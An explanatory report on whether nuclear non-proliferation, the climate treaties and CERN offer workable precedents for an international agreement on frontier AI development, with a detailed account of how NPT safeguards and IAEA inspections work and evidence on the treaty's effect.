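# Nuclear non-proliferation, climate agreements and CERN as precedents for coordinating AI development

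## What are the three precedents, and what would an AI agreement have to do?

Advocates of international coordination on artificial intelligence (AI) want states to agree on how companies and governments develop frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. No treaty yet limits how capable those systems may become. People who want such a treaty, or would accept a weaker agreement, often cite three precedents: the system that limits the spread of nuclear weapons, the climate treaties, and the European physics laboratory CERN.

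The nuclear system consists mainly of a treaty and an agency. Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, most states promise never to acquire nuclear weapons. The five that had exploded one before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) could keep theirs in return for a promise to pursue disarmament, and all parties have a right to civilian nuclear technology. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which US President Eisenhower proposed in 1953 and which was established in 1957, inspects nuclear material and facilities to check that nobody diverts material to weapons. The system coordinates restraint, in that a state that could build a bomb holds back on the understanding that its neighbours do the same.

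The climate treaties coordinate cuts in greenhouse gas emissions. In 1992 states adopted the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change. A framework convention sets aims and institutions and leaves binding limits to later agreements. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set such limits, but only for industrialised countries. The Paris Agreement of 2015 works by pledge and review, which means each state chooses its own target and reports on its progress. A scientific body, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), has assessed the evidence for governments since 1988.

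Twelve European states founded CERN near Geneva in 1954 to study the particles that make up matter. It does no weapons work, despite the word "nuclear" in its full name, the European Organization for Nuclear Research. Its members pool money to build particle accelerators, and their physicists share the machines and publish the results. CERN coordinates its members' spending and effort but does not limit what they may build at home.

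### Three problems and two games

These arrangements address different problems. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show how the problems differ. Suppose two states, A and B, must each decide whether to restrain themselves or race. In the tables below, A's payoff comes first, and a higher number is better.

In the prisoner's dilemma, each state would most like to race while the other holds back.

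| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B restrains, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by restraining. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by restraining. A scores one point more by racing in either case, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 2 each when they could have had 3. Better information does not help, because A would race even if it were certain that B would not. The payoffs have to change, and a guaranteed penalty of more than one point for racing would be enough.

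The assurance game swaps two of the numbers, so that mutual restraint is now what each state likes best.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Here A does best to restrain if B restrains and to race if B races. An agreement on restraint is self-enforcing, meaning each party prefers to keep it as long as the other does, even with no authority above them. But A may doubt that B will restrain. If A assigns probability *p* to B's restraint, restraining is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) to A and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so A restrains only if *p* is above one half. If restraining alone is a disaster, worth −4 instead of 1, *p* has to be above 6/7, or about 86%. Two states that both want restraint can therefore end up racing because neither is sure enough that the other will restrain. Verification, the process of establishing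 whether a party is keeping an agreement, helps directly in this game because it can raise *p*.

Rivals who fear each other's weapons may be in either game, depending on why they want their own. If a state wants a bomb only because its neighbour might get one, it is in the assurance game, and inspections showing that the neighbour has none may be enough to dissuade it. Inspection alone will not dissuade a state that wants a bomb in order to dominate its neighbour, because that state is in the prisoner's dilemma.

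Climate change is closer to a prisoner's dilemma with many players. In a simple example, each of 100 equal states can cut its emissions at a cost of 10, which brings benefits of 100 spread evenly across all the states. A state that cuts alone pays 10 and gets 1 back, but if all of them cut, each pays 10 and gets 100. Every state is better off if all cut than if none do, but each would gain even more by benefiting from the others' cuts without making its own, which economists call free-riding.

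CERN's founders had an easier problem. Suppose an accelerator costs 10 and is worth 6 to each of two states. Neither would build it alone, but if they split the cost, each gains 1. Neither benefits from backing out, because the accelerator won't be built without its share. This also has the form of an assurance game, but a state whose partner withdraws loses only a plan and some time.

Much of the disagreement about AI is over which of these problems it resembles. People who think a poorly controlled system would endanger its own builder tend to see an assurance game, while those who expect the first state past some level of capability to gain a lasting advantage see a prisoner's dilemma. AsiaOne's *UN chief urges global AI co-operation* (2026) reported that UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned in September 2026 against "a race to the bottom on AI safety". The phrase fits both games,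 although their remedies differ. The rivals may also disagree about which game they are in. If A has the payoffs of the assurance game and B those of the prisoner's dilemma, B races whatever A does, and A, knowing this, races too.

### What an AI agreement would act on

Making a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips that do many simple calculations in parallel. Developers link these chips in data centres, buildings that provide the necessary power and cooling. The model starts as a huge set of numbers with more or less random values. During a training run, the computer feeds in text, images or other data, measures how far off the model's predictions are, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error, repeating this for weeks or months. In later stages, it adjusts them according to how well the model completes tasks such as writing a program. The finished numbers are the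 model's weights. They fit in a file, and anyone who copies the file has the model, though running it still takes chips.

The usual measure of a training run is its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. Ten thousand chips that can each do 10¹⁵ operations a second, running at 40% of capacity for 100 days, perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Half as many chips would take twice as long. "Compute" means both this computation and the chips that supply it. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which some rule applies.

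An agreement would act on that process, but what it should achieve is a separate question. Proposals tend to conflate four aims that require very different things of states.

Sharing information would demand the least of governments. They would tell one another about accidents, test results and emerging dangers, giving up some secrecy but no capability. At a summit in Barbados in November 2026, Guterres asked for more openness about serious incidents and near misses, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The IPCC is a closer precedent for this than anything in the NPT.

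Safety rules go further because a developer must satisfy someone else before releasing a model. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that by July 2026 the heads of three leading developers, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, all wanted outside scrutiny of frontier models before release.

Limits on development would restrict the systems themselves, for instance by capping the size of training runs or banning some kinds of research. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) raised the possibility of limiting how much frontier capability may grow each year. In July 2026, Nobel laureates and other experts called for a "coordinated slowdown" with shared means of verification in the *Rome Declaration for an Unarmed and Disarming Peace* (2026), which the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists published. This aim depends most on verification, because a party that secretly exceeds a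 limit gains an advantage over everyone who keeps to it.

Joint development would move the most advanced work into a shared project, sometimes called a "CERN for AI". OpenAI's 2023 statement also mentioned that major governments could set up such a project. Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, pointed out that a joint laboratory can end a race only if states forbid the same research everywhere else, and that somebody then has to detect unauthorised projects. CERN never had to police accelerators elsewhere, so a laboratory of this kind would need to do much of what the IAEA does as well as what CERN does.

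### Who has used the comparisons

The idea of an "IAEA for AI" reached mainstream politics in the spring of 2023, about half a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Röhrlich's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* recounts that in May OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the US Senate that the creation of the IAEA was a precedent for regulating technology. In a statement later that month, OpenAI called for "something like an IAEA", an authority that could inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment for any project above a threshold of capability or compute. UN Secretary-General António Guterres backed the idea in June, according to Reuters' *UN chief backs idea of global AI watchdog like nuclear agency* (2023).

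By July 2026 Altman's "IAEA for AI" had come to mean, in Axios's summary, a US-led forum that certifies countries and companies and uses access to frontier models and markets as leverage. The actual IAEA has no such leverage. It inspects, weighs the evidence and can report a state to the UN Security Council, but, as Wasil stresses, it cannot punish anyone. Among Altman's competitors, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wanted an AI counterpart to FINRA, the industry-funded body that oversees American brokers, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted a counterpart to the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power to block a release.

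Hassabis had also endorsed a CERN for AI by late 2024. In February 2025, he cited climate as a sign that states were cooperating less, saying "Just look at climate" in Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025). *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, by Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, still proposes a framework convention for AI, the legal form used in the climate treaties.

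In 2026 several diplomats and former officials compared governing AI to governing nuclear technology. Ivonne A-Baki, Tonga's nominee for UN secretary-general, called in September for regulating AI in the same way as nuclear weapons, in an AFP interview published in Lrytas' *Kandidatė į JT vadoves* (2026). The next day, Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the chemical weapons inspectorate, cited the world's record with nuclear weapons and infectious diseases in a Time essay, *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026). In November Guterres told the Security Council that aviation, medicine and nuclear energy had earned public trust because governments held their makers to account, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). His comparison with reactor safety suggests different institutions from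 A-Baki's comparison with weapons control.

The US government has been less enthusiastic. After an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) judged that the US might support voluntary cooperation but oppose formal global structures.

### What a comparison can supply

Scholars have examined the nuclear case far more closely than politicians have. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use the analogy. Hatz, of Uppsala University, searched two citation databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language writing that paired AI with terms such as "arms control", "IAEA" and "CERN", then followed up reference lists. Each work had to be mainly about AI risk or governance, draw explicit lessons from the nuclear domain, engage closely with a nuclear case or theory, and make at least one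 recommendation. The 43 works deal with the early years of a transformative technology, international security and strategy, international institutions and agreements, or domestic safety regulation.

Critics of the comparison stress several differences. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military hardware, whereas AI has uses across the economy. Software is harder to detect than uranium. Private companies lead AI development, while states controlled nuclear technology from early on. AI also changes faster than institutions usually respond. Experts still disagree about how dangerous it is, and no event like the bombing of Hiroshima has settled the question.

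Röhrlich accepts that the technologies differ but thinks some of these contrasts rest on an oversimplified history of nuclear technology. The first international nuclear authority took more than a decade to build, and several people involved doubted that anyone could prevent the spread of the bomb, so Hiroshima did not simply convince leaders to stop it. Nuclear technology also did not come with a clear line between peaceful and dangerous uses. Most proliferation crises were disputes over where that line lay, and states settled it by negotiation. If that is right, the lack of an agreed line for AI today is weaker evidence against a treaty than it seems.

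Hatz replies to the critics that much of the literature does not depend on close similarity. Some authors borrow concepts, as Stafford and colleagues did when they combined the logic of nuclear rivalry with that of a patent race. In their model, spending on safety can raise the overall risk because it encourages developers to deploy less mature systems sooner, and closely matched competitors are especially dangerous. Other authors look for warnings, such as the failure of the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put dangerous nuclear activities under an international authority. It failed in part because the Soviet Union saw it as a way to lock in American dominance, and rivals might see a proposal that froze one country's lead in AI in much the same way. Governments also seriously discussed international ownership of nuclear technology, which makes it easier to discuss equally drastic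 options now. A comparison can therefore be useful even where nobody could copy the design, for example if it shows that nuclear-style inspection would fail for software.

This seems right but incomplete, and the review offers limited support for it. Hatz left out works that made no recommendation, which probably excluded some writers who think we can learn little from the comparison. Hatz also maps what authors have argued without testing whether their lessons are true, and nobody can yet check an AI treaty against their advice.

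The deeper difficulty is the small number of cases. The 43 studies of the nuclear precedent draw on the same few events, so they don't provide 43 independent pieces of evidence. Zaidi and Dafoe, who studied the Baruch Plan, acknowledge that they have a sample of one and a historical record that may be biased. Ord, who studied the Manhattan Project, notes that we can't directly observe what would have happened otherwise. Adding climate and CERN brings the number of famous precedents to three, but these differ in almost everything, including the number of parties, the stakes, the cost and the technology. If CERN flourished and the climate treaties struggled, any of those differences might be the reason. Comparisons between similar cases are more informative. The ozone treaty and the climate treaties both required many states to stop polluting a shared atmosphere, so a difference in their results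 is easier to trace to costs or treaty design than a difference between CERN and the NPT.

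## How does the nuclear non-proliferation system work?

States make their promises in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks whether states without nuclear weapons keep theirs, and a separate group of exporting countries restricts the trade in nuclear equipment.

### The bargain in the treaty

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), has eleven articles. Article I forbids the five nuclear-weapon states from giving nuclear weapons to anyone or helping other states make them. Article II forbids all other parties from receiving, making or acquiring such weapons, or seeking help to make them. The treaty recognizes only countries that tested a weapon before 1967 as nuclear-weapon states, so a country can't join the five by testing one later.

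Article III provides a way to check that states keep the promise in Article II. Each non-nuclear-weapon state must conclude an agreement with the IAEA that applies checks, called safeguards, to all nuclear material in the state's peaceful activities. The five nuclear-weapon states have no such duty, but each has volunteered some civilian facilities for inspection, partly to reassure other countries that inspections would not disadvantage their nuclear industries.

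States that agree not to acquire nuclear weapons get two things in return. Article IV recognises their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and requires parties that can help them develop it to do so. Article V also promised them cheap access to nuclear explosions for civil engineering, but states have since abandoned that idea. Article VI requires all parties to negotiate in good faith to end the arms race and disarm, but it sets no deadline or warhead target, and nobody inspects compliance. The treaty therefore places precise, verified duties on the states without nuclear weapons and a much vaguer one on the states that have them.

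Article X lets a party leave if the party itself decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must explain those events and give the other parties and the UN Security Council three months' notice. The treaty initially ran for 25 years, and in 1995 the parties extended it indefinitely. Amending it is very hard because an amendment needs the votes of a majority of parties, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every party then on the IAEA's Board of Governors.

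On the usual reading, Articles IV and X together allow a party to enrich uranium or separate plutonium under inspection, build up a stock, and then withdraw. Its inspection agreement normally ends at the same time. The IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), the model for these agreements, keeps them in force only while the state belongs to the NPT. Arms-control specialists call this kind of move breakout, meaning that a state leaves or breaks a limit and reaches the forbidden capability before others can respond. Inspectors cannot prevent it, but they can show other governments how much material a state holds, and so how little warning they might get.

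### Why inspectors follow the material

A nuclear bomb needs fissile material. When a neutron hits an atom of this material, the atom can split and release more neutrons, which split more atoms. The two main kinds are uranium-235 and plutonium-239. The basic principles of a bomb have been public for decades, but obtaining the material is generally the hardest step in making one.

About 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235. Almost all the rest is uranium-238, which is chemically the same and only about 1% heavier, so an enrichment plant has to repeat a very slight separation many times, usually in long chains of centrifuges. Plutonium occurs in nature only in traces. It forms in reactors when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons, and a reprocessing plant must then extract it from intensely radioactive spent fuel. Both routes need specialised industrial plants, so inspectors have a limited number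 of places to watch.

Fissile material is also easier to track than knowledge. Nobody can copy it, and it gives off radiation that instruments can detect through a container wall. Plutonium emits enough neutrons to measure directly. Uranium emits far fewer, so inspectors often fire neutrons into it and count those released when its atoms split. Proposals to count AI chips depend on chips being similarly scarce and traceable.

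The agency's safeguards glossary, IAEA (2022), defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of nuclear material from which the possibility of making a bomb cannot be ruled out, allowing for losses in manufacture. It defines conversion time as the time a state would need to turn the material into metal parts for a bomb.

| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time |
|---|---|---|
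| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days |
| Pure plutonium compounds, such as oxide | 8 kg | 1–3 weeks |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months |
| Highly enriched uranium metal (20% uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

These times rest on the pessimistic assumption that the state has already built the necessary plants and tested every other part of the bomb. They exclude the time needed to move the material and assemble the weapon.

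Detection time is how long inspectors have to notice a step towards a bomb, such as the time between a state removing material and having it ready for use. It determines how often they need to check. Detection probability is the chance that they will notice. The goals of the model agreement are "timely detection" of the diversion of significant quantities and deterrence through the risk of early detection. Timely detection is very demanding with plutonium metal, because a state could take it from a store and finish making bomb parts before an inspector's next monthly visit.

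### Declarations and accounts

Safeguards start with the state, which reports all its nuclear material to the IAEA, describes the design of each facility and keeps national accounts that the agency can check. States once had to submit a new facility's design only 180 days before nuclear material arrived. Under a rule from 1992, they must submit it as soon as they decide to build.

Full safeguards do not cover uranium ore, because the main procedures begin only when uranium is pure enough to be enriched or made into fuel. A state may also withdraw material from inspection for a military use that the NPT allows, such as powering submarines, if it first makes an arrangement with the agency.

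The model agreement also limits what inspectors may learn. The IAEA must ask for only the information it needs, protect commercial secrets and, if the state wishes, examine sensitive designs on the state's premises instead of taking them away. A state may reject individual inspectors, although the Board can consider the matter if repeated refusals impede inspections.

To check the accounts, the agency divides facilities into areas where it can measure everything that enters, leaves or stays. After each stocktake, the operator calculates the material unaccounted for, or MUF:

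MUF = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock

If an area starts with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 300 kg and ships out 280 kg, its books should show 520 kg. If the operator finds only 517 kg, the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 3 kg. Any such gap would need explaining in a store of intact fuel rods, since rods can be counted. But some gap is normal in a plant that handles powders and liquids, because material sticks to pipes and no measurement is exact.

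Measurement error is therefore a serious problem at large plants. The IAEA's glossary gives a standard uncertainty of 1% for closing the accounts of a plutonium reprocessing plant. For a plant that handles 800 kg between stocktakes, that is 8 kg, or one significant quantity. Suppose the agency investigates only when MUF exceeds twice the uncertainty, or 16 kg. If someone removes 8 kg, measurement error has to add at least another 8 kg to trigger an investigation, which happens only about 16% of the time. A lower threshold would catch more thefts but also produce more false alarms. More frequent accounting helps, but the agency cannot rely on accounts alone at such plants.

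### How many items must inspectors measure?

A state can also falsify the accounts. It might remove plutonium and leave the records unchanged, replace real fuel with dummy fuel, or borrow material from another site while inspectors are visiting. Inspectors therefore measure a random sample of items themselves.

Suppose there are *N* items and the state has tampered with *d* of them. If inspectors choose *n* items at random, each falsified item has a probability of 1 − *n*/*N* of escaping the sample. The probability that all *d* escape is roughly (1 − *n*/*N*)^*d*. Setting this equal to β, the highest acceptable probability of missing the diversion, and solving for *n* gives the formula in the glossary:

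n = N(1 − β^(1/d)), rounded up to a whole number

Take a store with 200 containers, each holding 2 kg of plutonium. To get a significant quantity of 8 kg, the state must empty at least four containers, so *d* = 4. For a 90% chance of detection, β is 0.1:

n = 200 × (1 − 0.1^(1/4)) = 200 × (1 − 0.562) ≈ 87.5

The inspectors have to check 88 containers. The formula is an approximation, and an exact calculation gives a 90.4% chance of detection. The agency also uses lower levels of effort. In the same store, inspectors check 32 containers for a 50% chance of detection and 11 for a 20% chance.

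The state could instead take some of the plutonium from more containers. If it removed half the plutonium from eight of them, inspectors would need to check only 51, but they would have to detect partly filled containers as well as empty ones. Taking 40 g from each of the 200 would also yield 8 kg. Any sample would then include a falsified container, but inspectors would have to detect a shortfall of just 2%. The formula works only when measurement error is negligible, so the agency splits its sample, using quick tests on many items and very precise measurements on a few.

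Inspectors' methods vary with the material. Spent fuel stored under water gives off a faint blue light, which inspectors can view from above the pool to tell real fuel from dummies. For the most precise results, they send small samples to the agency's laboratories at Seibersdorf in Austria, or to approved laboratories elsewhere.

### Seals, cameras and dust

After inspectors measure the nuclear material in a container, they seal the container so that they don't have to measure the material again at every visit. The seal, often a loop of wire or optical fibre with a unique identity, shows whether anyone has opened the container. Some electronic seals log every opening. Cameras record storage areas, and radiation detectors count fuel as it leaves certain reactors. Where the state agrees, the equipment sends the IAEA data that is encrypted and protected against forgery. A worker may break a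 seal by accident, so when inspectors find a broken seal, they measure the material again to check whether any is missing.

Environmental sampling can reveal activities that don't appear in the accounts. An inspector wipes a surface with a clean cotton cloth, and a laboratory looks for particles about a thousandth of a millimetre across. The mix of isotopes (forms of an element with different masses) in a particle can show how enriched the uranium is. Highly enriched particles found in a plant contradict a declaration that it makes only low-enriched fuel.

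The method is so sensitive that contamination is a risk. Inspectors normally work in pairs, with only one touching the cloth, and they may first take a sample from their own hands and clothes. Even a genuine trace does not show how much material the state has made, and it may have arrived on second-hand equipment, so the agency has to ask the state for an explanation and compare it with other evidence.

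### Looking for undeclared sites

For two decades, inspectors focused on material that states had declared, even though the agreements covered all nuclear material. This weakness became clear when the agency found undeclared material and secret sites in some inspected states, most famously Iraq. The agency began revising its methods in 1993, and in 1997 its Board approved the model for the Additional Protocol, a further agreement that states can choose to accept.

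The Additional Protocol requires a state to report more than its nuclear material. It must also report uranium mines, research related to producing nuclear fuel, and exports of specialised equipment and reactor materials, including heavy water and very pure graphite. Basic scientific research is exempt. Inspectors can also visit places that hold no declared material and take environmental samples there. They normally give at least 24 hours' notice, or two hours for another building on a site they are already inspecting. The state can cover equipment or restrict routes to protect secrets, as long as inspectors can still check what they came to check. Sampling across a whole region to look for an unknown plant would need separate approval from the Board.

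Inspectors cannot search an entire country, so the IAEA concentrates on the routes by which a state could technically obtain material for a bomb. Its *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) describes how analysts estimate how long each route would take, using a standard model of a secret plant and what they know of the state's industry. They class routes as taking up to two years, between two and five, or longer, and give more attention to quicker routes and those involving more sensitive material. They do not judge whether the state wants a bomb. This seems a sensible way to use a small inspectorate, but a secret plant is harder to find than a missing container because nobody knows how many places inspectors would need to search, and the sampling formula requires that number.

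### What the agency concludes each year

Each year the IAEA combines its inspection results with other information and reaches a conclusion about each state. The strongest, called the broader conclusion, is that all of a state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. The IAEA can draw it only for states that have both a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all nuclear material, and an Additional Protocol. Even then, the agency offers credible assurance rather than certainty.

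The IAEA's figures for 2024 cover 190 states:

| Arrangement | States | Conclusion for 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive agreement and Additional Protocol | 75 | All nuclear material remained in peaceful use |
| Comprehensive agreement and Additional Protocol | 61 | Declared material remained in peaceful use; the search for undeclared activity continued |
| Comprehensive agreement only | 31 | Declared material remained in peaceful use |
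| Agreement covering specified items (India, Israel, Pakistan) | 3 | The specified items remained in peaceful use |
| Voluntary agreement (the five nuclear-weapon states) | 5 | Material in selected facilities remained in peaceful use or left inspection as the agreements allow |
| Comprehensive agreement with an outdated exemption | 15 | None |

The last group consists of states that had reported little or no nuclear material and still use a 1974 text that suspends most inspection procedures. In 2005 the Board decided that this text was a weakness, and by June 2025 the number of states using it had fallen to 13. One of the 13 also has an Additional Protocol, which brings the number of states with both agreements to 137.

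Inspectors carried out more than 3,000 checks at over 1,300 locations in 2024. The regular budget for safeguards was roughly €150 million a year in the early 2020s. By 30 June 2025, 191 states had some form of safeguards agreement and 144 had an Additional Protocol. Three non-nuclear members of the NPT still had no comprehensive agreement at that point. Two of them, Guinea and Somalia, brought theirs into force in 2026, according to the *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) from the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS.

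For 2025, according to the same statement, the agency again reached its broader conclusion for 75 states, while 63 others with both agreements were still under evaluation. A state can miss out on the broader conclusion without being under suspicion. Ukraine did so because conditions beyond its control kept inspectors from verifying some material, and the agency found no sign of diversion there. The agency could not reach any conclusion about material at several sites in Iran. IAEA (2026) records that the agency also stopped all field checks there in February 2026 because of a military conflict.

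### From a finding to the Security Council

When inspectors cannot resolve a discrepancy, the agency's director general reports it to the Board of Governors, a body of 35 member states. The Board can call on a state to take urgent action, such as admitting inspectors, even while the state and the agency are disputing what their agreement requires.

Under the model agreement, the Board can act without proof that a state is making a bomb if it finds that the agency cannot verify that nobody has diverted material. Otherwise, a state would benefit from hiding evidence. Before acting, the Board must give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure it. It may then report the case to the IAEA's members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. It can also cut off the agency's technical help, ask for the return of material the agency supplied, and suspend the state's rights as a member.

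The Board's freedom to withhold a report is disputed. The IAEA's founding statute requires the Board to report non-compliance, whereas the model safeguards agreement says that it "may" report an inability to verify. The IAEA defines non-compliance as a violation of the safeguards agreement, which could in principle include submitting a form late as well as hiding a nuclear plant. VCDNP (2022), from a non-proliferation centre in Vienna, notes that differences in wording between the legal documents have led to debate over what non-compliance means. In practice, the governments on the Board must judge how serious a failure is, and their alliances can affect that judgement.

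Only the Security Council can impose penalties that bind every UN member. Its five permanent members are the five states that the NPT allows to have nuclear weapons, and any of them can veto a resolution. A report can reach the Council without a new finding of non-compliance. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a report on Iran, went to the IAEA's Board and the Council at the same time because the Board had asked for reports on the Council's resolutions.

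### Controls on suppliers

Article III also applies to exporters. No party may supply a non-nuclear-weapon state with nuclear material, or with equipment specially designed to process it, unless the material involved comes under safeguards. The treaty does not specify the equipment, so in 1971 a group of exporting states began meeting under a Swiss official, Claude Zangger, to agree on a list. They called it a trigger list because exporting anything on it triggers the requirement for safeguards.

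In 1974 India, which had not joined the NPT, tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main nuclear exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which included France, then also outside the treaty. The group's guidelines, which the IAEA has published since 1978, now have two parts. Part 1 covers nuclear material, reactors, plants for enrichment and reprocessing, and the technology behind them. Exporters are to set conditions on physical security and resale to third countries, and to show special restraint over the most sensitive exports. Part 2 covers dual-use goods, which have ordinary industrial uses but could also help a weapons programme. Some machine tools and strong alloys, for example, can be used to make centrifuges.

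Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group adopt its guidelines by consensus, and each government applies them through its own export licences. The guidelines are not a treaty, and the IAEA neither belongs to the group nor takes part in its decisions. A state that cannot buy a centrifuge plant has to develop one or smuggle in the parts, which takes time and makes detection more likely. Under the Additional Protocol, the IAEA can also compare one country's reported exports with what the buyer has declared. But a country with a strong enough industry can make the equipment itself, and a supplier outside the group can sell what its members refuse to.

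## Did the non-proliferation system keep the number of nuclear states low?

Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than officials feared in the early 1960s. In March 1963, when only the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France had them, President Kennedy warned that "15 or 20 or 25 nations" might have them in the 1970s. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, gives the treaty some of the credit for the difference but says it is hard to tell how much.

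Kennedy was drawing on a secret study by his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, as Carl Robichaud of the charity Longview Philanthropy recounts in Asterisk magazine. McNamara thought eight more states might have the bomb by 1973: China, Israel, India, South Africa, Sweden, Australia, Japan and Germany. Only China and Israel had it by then. India tested a device in 1974 and South Africa later built a small arsenal, so he was eventually right about half the list. The bigger mistake was expecting many more states to follow as the cost of a bomb fell.

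Forecasters often assumed that any state able to build a bomb would do so. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote in 1960 that no country able to build nuclear weapons had yet resisted the temptation. After India's test, the CIA listed ten more countries that might build them. Only Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea have done so since.

| Outcome | States |
|---|---|
| Built weapons and kept them | United States, Russia (as the Soviet Union), Britain, France, China, Israel, India, Pakistan, North Korea |
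| Built weapons and dismantled them | South Africa |
| Inherited Soviet weapons and gave them up | Belarus, Kazakhstan, Ukraine |
| Considered or pursued weapons but are not known to have built any | Sweden, Canada, Australia, Argentina, Brazil, Iraq, Libya, Syria, Iran (which denies it) and others |

The last row is incomplete because governments hide weapons programmes, and scholars disagree about when studying nuclear weapons counts as pursuing them. The forecasters were still right that many governments were interested, but they did not foresee how many would stop exploring or pursuing these weapons.

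### Why the low number does not prove that the treaty worked

States with no interest in nuclear weapons gave up nothing by joining the NPT. Argentina, Brazil, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa stayed out in the early years, and several had active weapons programmes. Sceptics such as the political scientist Richard Betts therefore see the treaty as a result of non-proliferation rather than a cause.

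Comparing members with non-members can make a treaty look effective when it isn't, because states that don't want the bomb may be more likely to join. Suppose 20 of 100 states want the bomb, and each of those 20 has a 30% chance of starting a programme whether or not it joins. All 80 uninterested states join, along with 5 of the interested ones. The 85 members will start 1.5 programmes on average (5 × 0.3), a rate of less than 2%, compared with 30% among the 15 non-members. Members would therefore seem about 17 times less likely to start a programme.

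The treaty may have restrained some members that wanted the bomb. Some governments may have joined because their allies pressed them or because they needed foreign nuclear technology, and then found that inspections made a secret programme too risky. In other countries, a new leader may have regretted a predecessor's decision to join but been unable to expel the inspectors without revealing a plan to build a bomb. As CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* explains, outsiders cannot reliably tell these states apart from those that never wanted the bomb, because they all have reason to say they never did.

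### What the statistics show

In a 2016 study, Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu made the most thorough attempt to correct for this problem. They compared country-years (one country in one year) and used a statistical model to estimate how likely a country was to have ratified the NPT, given its other characteristics. They then paired country-years inside the treaty with similar ones outside it and ran a regression on the matched sample. Ideally, each pair would be two states with the same reasons to want the bomb, only one of which had joined the treaty.

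They estimated that a state outside the treaty had a 6.65% probability of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, compared with 1.14% for a member, a reduction of 83%. They also found that membership made a state less likely to acquire nuclear weapons.

Matching can correct only for factors that researchers can observe, and governments tend to hide a desire for nuclear weapons. If states with a stronger hidden desire were less likely to join, the study overstates the treaty's effect. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that the influence of hidden factors would have to be quite large to reverse the direction of their result. But a weaker influence could still mean that the true reduction is well below 83%.

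Comparing NPT members with non-members could also miss part of the treaty's effect. Export controls and the stigma of acquiring nuclear weapons made a weapons programme harder for non-members too. If the NPT strengthened those pressures, it restrained both groups, and the difference between them does not capture its effect on non-members.

Treaty membership was associated with less proliferation in six of the 13 quantitative studies that Fuhrmann and Lupu surveyed. The other seven had mixed results or no significant relationship. All these studies depend on a small number of weapons programmes, so reclassifying a few events can change a result.

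Kaplow, in *Research*, describes a different test, using data on weapons programmes from 1968 to 2010. Members of the non-proliferation regime were more likely to pursue the bomb when there had been more violations in recent years. We would expect this if many states are in an assurance game, each willing to hold back as long as it trusts the others to do so. The evidence is not conclusive, since easier access to technology could cause both the violations and the new programmes that follow. In a later study, Kaplow built statistical models from one period's data, tested their predictions on other periods, and found that the causes of proliferation had changed over time. An average effect from past decades may therefore be a poor guide to the 2020s.

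The treaty's promise of peaceful nuclear technology may even have worked against its main purpose. Kaplow and Robert Brown studied the technical help that the IAEA has provided since 1972 and found that states were more likely to seek weapons if they had received help with producing and handling nuclear fuel. Here too the direction of cause is uncertain, because a state that wanted a bomb had good reason to ask for such help.

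### Rival explanations

Technical difficulty does little to explain why some of the richest countries, such as Japan and Germany, never built a bomb. Both had the industry to do it, and Pakistan and North Korea succeeded with far less. Robichaud, in Asterisk, estimates that about two dozen countries keep some nuclear capability as a hedge. Difficulty mattered more for states such as Libya, which had to buy much of their equipment abroad, and export controls accounted for part of that difficulty.

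American protection better explains why Japan, West Germany and other US allies did not build nuclear weapons. The United States offered security guarantees to allies in Europe and Asia if they would forgo the bomb, while the Soviet Union suppressed its own allies' nuclear ambitions. This explanation works less well for neutral Sweden and the many other states that belonged to neither bloc.

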